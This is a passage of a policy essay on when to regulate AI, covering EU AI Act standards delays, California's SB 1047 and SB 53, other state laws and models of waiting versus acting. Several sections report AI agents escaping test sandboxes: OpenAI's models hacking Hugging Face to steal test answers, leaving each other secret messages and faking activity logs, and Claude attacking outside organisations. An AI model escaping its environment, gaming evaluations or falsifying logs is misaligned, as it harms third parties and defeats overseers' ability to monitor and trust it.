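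That preference is understandable for most product laws, where industry knows far more than officials do. Here it meant that the EU moved the law's start dates to fit the drafting. The Commission had already said that its staff had enough expertise to judge the standards, though writing them would have taken many more people. In October 2026 it proposed changing the rules for standards in general, with clearer deadlines, a target of four years instead of six, and clearer conditions for common specifications. Six years from the request for AI standards would end in May 2029, well after both new start dates, so the Commission may still need to fall back on common specifications.

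### Standards or lobbying

The Commission called its amendments "technical in nature" and did no separate impact assessment. It estimated that the delay would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Critics saw the amendments as political. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and to the weakening of several duties. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, wrote with LobbyControl that the proposal was "an unprecedented attack on digital rights" and that large technology companies had shaped it. If they are right, the missing standards were mainly an excuse for the amendments.

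Some evidence supports them. In April 2025 the United States government pressed the Commission for a delay, according to the technology site Dataconomy. Governments then debated a "stop the clock" plan, allegedly after approaches from Washington and large AI companies (Kreab's *Why the European Commission cannot (and should not) seek to turn back*). The Omnibus also relaxed duties that need no standard, such as companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. It postponed the duty on quality management along with the rest, although the standard for it came out that same month. A law meant only to deal with missing standards could have kept that duty closer to its original date.

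The standards really were missing, and committee members had warned about it long before the Commission proposed anything. The 2025 debate about stopping the clock concerned the rules for general-purpose AI models, which matter most to the largest American developers. Those rules took effect on time, and the Omnibus did not change them. If those developers had controlled the decision, their own rules would have been the obvious ones to postpone. The missing standards probably explain why the EU had to act, and lobbying may explain why it relaxed so many other rules at the same time.

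In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus from the opposite side. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only bought time. The delay satisfied neither Raposo, who wants the duties lightened, nor the consumer groups, who want them sooner.

A related charge is that large companies dominate the committee itself. Outsiders cannot confirm this or rule it out, because the committee does not publish its minutes or its experts' employers. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025. The Commission replied that it did not hold that information, and that in a survey by the committee's own task group, more than half the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities. That result depends on who answered and how consultants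 described themselves. Smith called it an "oversimplification" to say that big technology companies were delaying the work on purpose. On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) cleared the Commission of maladministration but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

### The faster track for general-purpose models

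The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Developers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with building weapons. These duties took effect before the Act's rules for high-risk systems, although legislators started on them later.

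| Step | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts start on the detail | May 2023 | September 2024 |
| First due date | End of April 2025 | 2 May 2025 |
| Result | One standard in July 2026, others unfinished | Code of practice, 10 July 2025 |
| Duties begin | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |
| Enforcement begins | With the duties | August 2026 |

Until harmonised standards exist, developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write it, and more than 1,000 companies, academics and other participants commented on their drafts. The experts finished in just over nine months, ten weeks after their deadline but three weeks before the duties started. The Commission used the same method for a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content and published the final version in June 2026,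 before the labelling duties began that August (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*).

Control over the drafting explains much of the difference. The 13 experts could reject an objection and move on, while CEN and CENELEC need agreement among national bodies. The code also concerns a small number of developers, several of which had already published safety policies, whereas the high-risk duties cover everything from exam software to medical devices. The act also let the Commission write common rules itself if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025, so developers who disliked the experts' drafts had to consider what officials might write instead. The Commission's fallback power for the high-risk standards had no such date.

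The code was also easier to write because much of it describes how a company should organise itself. Its eighth commitment requires developers to assign four responsibilities for risk, give the people who hold them enough staff, money and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Writing that commitment did not require anyone to agree on a test like the one the emergency-call company needs. The experts also saved time by leaving some questions about what the commitments mean for later. The Commission published its legal analysis of this one more than 15 months after the code. Signing the code is also voluntary. Meta refused, though the act still binds it.

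The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for their first year, until 2 August 2026. The Omnibus widened the role of the Commission's AI Office, which now also supervises most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, according to the law firm Cooley.

The first test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the AI Office asked both companies for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3 percent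 of a company's yearly sales.

Five months from disclosure to a possible investigation is short compared with most delays in American agencies. Unlike the American officials who blocked Fable in June, the Commission also had a law written for AI models. But the act exempts research, both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers dispute whether it applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers who doubt that the act applies are right, the Commission can fine a developer over a model on the market but not over one that breaks out of a test before release, and changing that would take another amendment.

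## California's expert panel and the state laws on frontier AI

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The governor vetoed it and consulted experts instead, whereas the EU had passed its law first and then waited for experts. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. From 2026, developers would also have needed an outside audit every year.

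Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Eight California members of Congress had written to him calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", Mission Local reports, and OpenAI's leaders had also opposed it. Newsom asked a group of academics, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, to advise the state. They published a draft in March 2025 and their final report on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech (2025).

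| Interval | From | To | Months | Who held the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem to request | February 2024 (SB 1047 introduced) | September 2024 (veto) | 8 | Legislature, then governor |
| Request to expert product | September 2024 | June 2025 | 9 | Expert panel |
| Product to binding rule | June 2025 | September 2025 (SB 53 signed) | 3 | Legislature, then governor |
| Rule to compliance | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 | Companies |

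Companies' new duties took effect 15 months after the veto of SB 1047. Most of that bill would have taken effect in January 2025, so the veto delayed them by a year. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Two years is a fair estimate for audits, which SB 1047 would have required from 2026 and which no state will require before 2028.

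The last two intervals were short because Wiener did not wait for the panel. He introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the Senate passed it on 28 May, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). At that stage the bill mainly contained whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. In July he added safety duties based on the panel's report, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes.

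### What the panel recommended and what the law kept

The panel summed up its approach as "trust but verify". AI companies know far more about their models than any government does, so the state should make them disclose what they know and give outsiders ways to check it. The panel recommended whistleblower protection, outside evaluation of models and a system for reporting harmful events. It did not endorse or oppose any specific bill.

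SB 53 follows much of the panel's advice. According to the California Assembly analysis, an Assembly committee added a requirement to disclose when a model passes a dangerous level of ability and a revenue threshold to spare small startups, citing the panel's report for changes of this kind. But the bill does not require outside evaluation, which the panel favoured.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
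|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required, with a duty of reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Required, and the developer must follow what it published |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, for a narrower list |

### How SB 53 works without an agency

The law covers developers that train models above a computing threshold, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must each publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, which results would cause concern and how they would respond. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also publish a report with each new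 model.

Developers must report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, according to the text published by Counsel Stack.

The law holds each company to its own framework, so no agency has to approve the framework or write a rule first. Suppose a developer writes that it will not release a model able to help amateurs make a pathogen until outside testers have spent 30 days trying to defeat its safeguards. If it releases the model after ten days of testing, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, even though the statute itself doesn't require 30 days. A competitor that promised no outside testing could release a similar model the same week without breaking this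 part of the law. The first developer can drop its promise later, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

This design let California start regulating, but it left the law hard to update. Each year, beginning in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology reviews which models and developers the law should cover and reports to the legislature, but it can only recommend changes. The department is not required to review the definition of a reportable incident, which caused problems in 2026.

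### The first year

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had violated it by releasing a coding model without following its own framework, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. The company disputed the accusation, and no enforcement case has become public.

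The attack on Hugging Face in July was a harder test of SB 53. OpenAI had told its models to hack only inside a sealed test environment, but they broke out and attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, KQED reports. On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, which did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

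Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why a company may not have to report an incident. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company has to settle all of this before it knows whether it must report, although reports are meant to help officials answer these questions.

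When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, according to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes the deception part of the test much easier to meet. The official had given his view more than two weeks before this evidence, the best available, was public. Even with it, OpenAI could still have argued that the requirement of a higher catastrophic risk was not met.

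The gap probably deprived the state of some warning. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If the law had covered that activity, a report would have been due by the middle of June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials might not have acted on the report, since the law gives them no power to stop a test.

The public cannot tell how many incidents companies reported in 2026, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services is not due to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

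When California sued OpenAI, it relied on much older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with a subpoena on 30 September and filed suit on 16 November, less than four months after it disclosed the hack. The complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and that it disclosed only 27 incidents of lost control before acknowledging more than 80 to investigators. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

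The case supports Dickinson's argument that general law can deal with new technology, but the remedy is less impressive. Penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the two defendants would owe $400,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of them. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the money, but it would bind only OpenAI, and only after the state had won.

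### Did the year improve the law?

Wiener thinks California lost by waiting. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July incident, and he is probably right. Its list of reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, which describes what happened much better than anything in SB 53. OpenAI could still have disputed whether it had to report the incident, because SB 1047 also required that the incident demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote that state's AI safety law, also calls the veto a mistake, arguing that governments plan for attacks before they happen.

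Newsom's office answers that SB 53 dealt with the same subject and was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, gives a fuller defence. It favours a law that produces evidence for later laws, because acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. It also notes that New York and Illinois have copied the approach, which suggests that other legislators found the panel's work acceptable. Cuéllar, who helped to lead the panel, co-wrote the report and has since joined Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates.

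Some of the changes were improvements. A revenue threshold is a better way to spare small companies than one based on training cost, which falls as computing gets cheaper. Public frameworks also let groups such as the Midas Project check a company's conduct against its promises.

The law's gaps are harder to attribute to the experts. The panel recommended outside evaluation and incident reporting, but SB 53 omits the first and includes only a very narrow form of the second. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) makes a similar case about whistleblower protections, which legislators narrowed in late amendments. Consulting the panel may have made a law politically possible, because Newsom signed SB 53 after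 refusing its predecessor. But the panel's nine months of research don't appear to explain the lack of audits, since the panel did not advise against them.

Newsom has since changed his mind on several points. On 18 September 2026 he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which asked for advice on audits by verifiers based inside the labs, a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of reportable incidents. The first two had been in the bill he vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The advice was due on 16 November, and Newsom published it on 18 November.

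This second round took two months instead of nine. It had a deadline and a short list of specific questions, and the state agency that wrote the report consulted only four outside experts. It could also build on the first panel's work. The new report went further than SB 1047 had. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI developers, have power to order an emergency shutdown, and be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

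Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, almost 18 months after the Hugging Face attack. The legislature can make a law effective immediately only with a two-thirds vote.

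### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours instead of 15 days to report critical safety incidents. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first state law to do so, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

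The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Copying California saved the other two states some drafting, but they also copied its overly narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws define the term identically, so New York's shorter deadline would not have helped with Hugging Face. If California now widens its definition, the other two will have to pass their own amendments.

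Arnold and Llerena want legislatures to give an agency narrow power to adjust what companies must report. This would bring back some agency delay, but only for changes to a law already in force. Companies would keep reporting under the old definition while the agency worked on a new one, so a slow rulemaking would do much less harm than if companies had no duty until the rule was finished.

### Waiting for auditors

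The parts of these laws that depend on outside checking are the furthest from working. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state approve independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models for safety. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire a verification organisation or an auditor.

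| Task | Who must act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First recommendations on which models and developers SB 53 covers | California Department of Technology | January 2027 |
| Plan for the public computing cluster | California Government Operations Agency | January 2027 |
| Criteria for independent verification organisations | California Government Operations Agency | May 2027 |
| Register of AI auditors | California Government Operations Agency | January 2029 by law, December 2027 by Newsom's order |
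| First yearly audits | Large developers in Illinois | From 2028 |

Newsom's order made the start date for California's register of auditors 13 months earlier. If the agency keeps to the new date, it will start registering auditors about a month before the Illinois audits begin. Under the original date, Illinois would have been requiring audits for a year before California had a list of qualified auditors.

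AI auditors do not yet have agreed standards comparable to those accountants use to audit a company's books, and only a handful of groups have examined a frontier developer from the inside. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills partly because national and international AI standards were still developing, Xinhua reports. The EU had the same problem with missing standards, and an audit mandate could also end up waiting for them.

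The investigation of the OpenAI hack suggests what audits may be like without firm rules. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to study how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. They still produced the most useful public account of the incident, but OpenAI had invited them and could set the terms. A law requiring audits would have to prevent companies from doing so.

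### Letting companies set their own standard

Critics of SB 53 object that a company can comply by promising little. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, warned in 2026 that many of them were quietly walking back safety commitments. A developer that writes a strict framework takes on legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer one avoids, so the law may reward careful wording more than safe practices.

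The Carnegie report responds that the companies hold much of the expertise. A legislature that fixed the tests in 2025 would have written them for models that were out of date within months. Publishing the frameworks also lets customers, journalists and regulators compare them, and the weakest can embarrass the company that wrote it. This worked to some extent, since OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law after the hack.

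The case for disclosure was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Disclosure was supposed to produce evidence for stricter rules, but the most important evidence of 2026 came from voluntary reports and outside researchers because the law did not require companies to disclose it. The November recommendations reject outright the idea of companies setting their own standards, and say the state should set the baseline. A state that does this will need an agency that can write the baseline and keep it current, so it will face the delays that SB 53 avoided.

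### The federal objection

The Trump administration objects that fifty states could produce fifty sets of AI rules, which would burden companies, especially startups, and let one state govern products sold everywhere. The panel published its report in June 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate later removed. The panel argued that well-designed state laws could protect consumers and still leave room for federal action, according to Government Technology. Trump's December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to consider withholding some broadband money from states whose laws they thought burdensome. The order cannot itself cancel a state law, because that takes Congress or a court.

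The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weak for these three laws. They apply mainly to a few very large companies, and startups are exempt from most of the duties. A developer that had to report an incident in New York within 72 hours could send the same document to California twelve days before California's deadline. The complaint is stronger against a law like Colorado's first AI Act, which would have covered thousands of employers and lenders.

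Some opponents of SB 1047 prefer a national law. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight who wrote to Newsom, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna wants a federal institute with power to regulate how companies train models. OpenAI supported California's two audit laws while urging Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. But Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, so overriding state laws now would reduce frontier developers' duties.

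The federal side has a better argument about secrets and national security. Arnold and Llerena, who support stronger reporting, accept that states often lack the resources and expertise for such cases, and note that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about internal models. The federal argument will become stronger if California adopts its new recommendations. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable to American users in June, Anthropic had to switch it off for everyone. A shutdown order from California could likewise cut off users in Texas, who have no vote there. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum, which would at least bring the decision to legislators whom those users elect.

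## When it is better to wait

Delay and bad rules both do harm, and legislators who act before they understand a technology are more likely to write a bad rule. Supporters of waiting add that an early law can be hard to remove, and that courts can deal with many harms under older laws while the experts work.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma that a technology is easy to control only before anyone knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

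Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 engineers and officials could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the damage, but too much else depends on cars to change them easily. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that other technologies and habits grow up around an invention, so changing it means changing all of them.

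Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised decision-makers to choose options they could easily correct, though people cite his dilemma both for acting early and for waiting. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition, under which a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only a little damage, which they can soon undo. Collingridge was writing about technologies, but the same test applies to laws. It favours a modest rule that legislators can quickly repeal at least as much as it favours no rule.

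Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes might be. He also thinks complete ignorance is rare. People in 1990 could predict the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could predict those of a petrol car. This also weakens the case for waiting, since a government that says it knows too little to act usually knows something. Many of the harms people fear from AI, such as fraud and hacking, are old ones that have become easier to commit.

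Regulators have done better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Governments did best where a technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with exhaust fumes. Rules that made cars cleaner came only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. The article counts such late regulation as a success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. Governments also managed nuclear power well, partly because a few competent operators ran the plants. They struggled with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". AI partly resembles both cases, since only a few companies train the most capable models, but anyone can download a similar one some months later.

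### The option to regulate later

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute defends waiting with an idea from finance. A real option is a company's right, but not its obligation, to make an investment later. A company that owns an oil field can drill now or wait to see where the price goes. Once it drills, it can no longer wait, and the ability to wait is worth more when prices are uncertain. Rinehart argues that regulators have the same kind of option. A law should therefore bring enough benefit to cover both its own costs and the value of the flexibility that legislators give up by passing it.

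He responds to fears of harm in the meantime by arguing that existing law already applies. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also cites discrimination cases, consumer protection law and product recalls. He accepts that companies pay for the uncertainty, which is one reason some of them lobby for federal rules. For existential risks, he thinks detection matters more than prevention.

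The option to act later is only valuable to someone who can act in time. An oil company can start drilling within months of a price rise, but Congress has had the Copyright Office's advice on digital replicas for 28 months without passing a law. Oil also stays in the ground until its owner drills, while AI products keep spreading as Congress waits.

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), finds option value in slowing the technology rather than the law. In its model, a company decides how fast to scale up a technology that nobody can later scale back. People learn about the technology's dangers partly through use and partly as time passes. Scaling up slowly preserves the choice to stop. The paper recommends capping how far the company can scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as information arrives. It proves that this cap gives the best worst-case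 result, whatever the company privately learns and even if it cares too little about harm to others. The model has only one company, so it leaves out the problem of rivals in countries without a cap.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, that gradual adoption is best while society learns about the risks. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster.

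Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gives Rinehart's side better support. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harm as time passes, regardless of how much they use the technology. Gans assumes that harm shows up only through use, so slowing adoption also slows learning. Suppose an AI system brings benefits of 1 a year and, if it turns out to be harmful, does damage of 4 a year. Over a single year, a government should allow it only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If a year of full use would show whether the system is harmful, and the government could then withdraw it, allowing it would be worthwhile over two years at any chance of harm up to 40 percent under Gans's payoffs, ignoring discounting. If nobody could withdraw it, full adoption would be best only below about 14 percent.

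### Mistakes that last

Supporters of waiting also argue that legislators rarely correct their mistakes. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) calls statutes "sticky" because companies build their business around a new law, compliance staff come to depend on it, and inertia keeps it in force even if it is badly designed. A large state's mistake can also spread. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and manufacturers met it with flame retardants that may be toxic. Dickinson and Frazier expect the same trouble from AI laws that cover models above a computing-power threshold, because ordinary models will eventually cross it.

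Thierer's *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. Some of those rules presumably never needed a change, so the figures overstate the problem of outdated rules, but OSHA's workplace standards from the 1970s show that it is real.

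AI rules have been much less durable so far. Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect, the EU postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, and the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr after a year. Unlike the furniture rule, AI laws face a rich industry determined to remove them, so an early mistake that hurts AI companies is likely to be corrected, while one that benefits the largest of them may last. Dickinson himself warns that big technology companies tend to shape the rules that govern them.

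### A small model of the choice

Simple arithmetic shows the tradeoff. Suppose a technology has a probability *p* of being harmful, in which case it does harm *H* every year. A rule would remove the harm, but if the technology is harmless, the rule costs *C* a year without any benefit. Experts can find out whether the technology is harmful with a study that takes *T* years, and repealing a needless rule takes another *R* years.

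Waiting causes a loss only if the technology is harmful, and the harm lasts for the length of the study, so the expected loss is *pHT*. Acting now causes a loss only if the technology is harmless, and the needless cost lasts through the study and the repeal, so the expected loss is (1−*p*)*C*(*T*+*R*).

Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of causing harm worth 100 a year, and a law restricting it would cause a loss of 10 a year if the technology turned out to be harmless. A study takes two years, and repealing the law would take one more. The expected loss is 0.2 × 100 × 2 = 40 from waiting for the study and 0.8 × 10 × 3 = 24 from acting now. The legislature should therefore act now, although the technology is probably harmless.

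| Case | Waiting costs | Acting now costs | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 100 a year | 40 | 24 | Act |
| Harm of 50 a year | 20 | 24 | Wait |
| Harm of 100, doubling in the second year | 60 | 24 | Act |
| Harm of 50, doubling in the second year | 30 | 24 | Act |
| Harm of 100, repeal takes four years | 40 | 48 | Wait |
| Harm of 100, early rule stops only half of it | 40 | 44 | Wait |
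| Harm of 100, study has to be done twice | 80 | 40 | Act |

The table shows that waiting can be justified either because a law would be hard to repeal or because it would be badly written. With harm of 100 a year, waiting is better if repeal takes more than three years, or if a rule written without the study's findings removes less than 60 percent of the harm until the study is finished.

With harm of 50 a year, however, the advantage of waiting is only 4. Once the study is done, the harm continues until the legislature turns it into a rule. The advantage disappears if that takes more than five months, and Congress has usually taken years.

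The advantage of waiting also disappears if some of the harm is irreversible. The model assumes that a rule ends the harm, but no rule can recall stolen data or a dangerous AI model that people have already downloaded. If the harm is 50 a year, a lasting loss of just over 20 is enough to make acting better than waiting. A climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) has the same pattern. Waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a nearby tipping point favour early action.

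Acting is riskier because a needless rule can also do irreversible damage. For example, it can drive a startup out of business, and repealing the rule would not bring the startup back.

The model also favors the experts by assuming that their study answers the question. If the METR trend held, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow about elevenfold during a two-year study, so the experts could easily give a good answer about obsolete models. If they then had to start again, each further year would add 20 to the cost of waiting and only 8 to the cost of acting.

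### The AI chip diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. The rule exempted 18 allies, capped exports to about 120 countries and barred exports to adversaries such as China and Russia, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It also included the first American export controls on AI models, and the department issued it despite warnings from much of the technology industry, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

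The Commerce Department used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives 15 May as both the comment deadline and the compliance date, so officials could not have answered the comments before companies had to comply. On 13 May, two days before that date, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security told its staff not to enforce the rule. The bureau said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

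The government wrote a sweeping rule in a hurry, ignored objections and dropped it within four months. This resembles the failures that Dickinson and Frazier warn about, but the harm was limited because companies never had to follow the rule's main requirements. BIS formally repealed it only about eighteen months later, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, but the order not to enforce it had already removed most of the burden. The remaining harm was the cost of four months' preparation and some resentment abroad.

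The withdrawal also followed an election rather than a study. Nobody found out whether the caps would have kept chips away from China or mainly hurt American sales, so the episode isn't evidence that more research would have produced a better rule.

The original worry soon returned. A new interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that buyers there might divert them, though it exempts most sales to companies with American headquarters. It also restricts chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

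A supporter of waiting can argue that the second rule is better aimed because it adds five countries, while the first capped about 120, but a critic can answer that the government had neither rule for eighteen months. Deciding who is right would require knowing how many chips reached China through those countries in that time, and BIS gave no figure in its announcement.

The Commerce Department can impose and drop export controls quickly, as it did again with Mythos in June 2026. This makes acting early less risky, because a mistake doesn't last. In the model, the loss from acting is 16 instead of 24 if repeal takes no time. But a rule that the next government can stop enforcing overnight may not remove the harm for long.

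### The early commercial internet

The usual example of successful restraint is the internet of the 1990s. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users posted. The following year the Clinton administration announced that the private sector should lead the development of online commerce and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. In 1998 Congress temporarily barred new taxes on internet access. Dickinson quotes Maureen Ohlhausen, then an FTC commissioner, who wrote in 2014 that the internet's massive benefits came from "entrepreneurs' freedom to experiment". Thierer adds that officials still played a part by holding workshops and bringing companies and other groups together to agree on informal standards, which he calls soft law.

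Waiting suited the early web for reasons included in the model. Few people were online, the most common harms were fraud and other losses that courts could compensate, and companies could change a website overnight. Existing fraud law applied from the start, much as Rinehart recommends for AI.

Critics doubt that restraint explains the success. The law professor Anu Bradford, whom Dickinson also cites, calls the choice between digital regulation and innovation a false one. She attributes Europe's weaker technology industry mostly to other factors, such as fragmented markets and a shortage of capital for risky companies. America in the 1990s also had a large single market and plenty of venture capital, so it is hard to tell how much restraint contributed.

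American restraint was not complete either. COPPA was a narrow early rule, and online business kept growing after it. Congress kept its option to regulate adult privacy for a quarter of a century without using it, and the results there look worse. Companies built large businesses on collecting personal data, and by the time the FTC asked about "commercial surveillance" in 2022, the practice was entrenched and hard to change, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma.

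### When waiting pays

Waiting is a good choice if the harm is small or reversible, the experts can finish before the facts change, and new evidence will emerge in the meantime.

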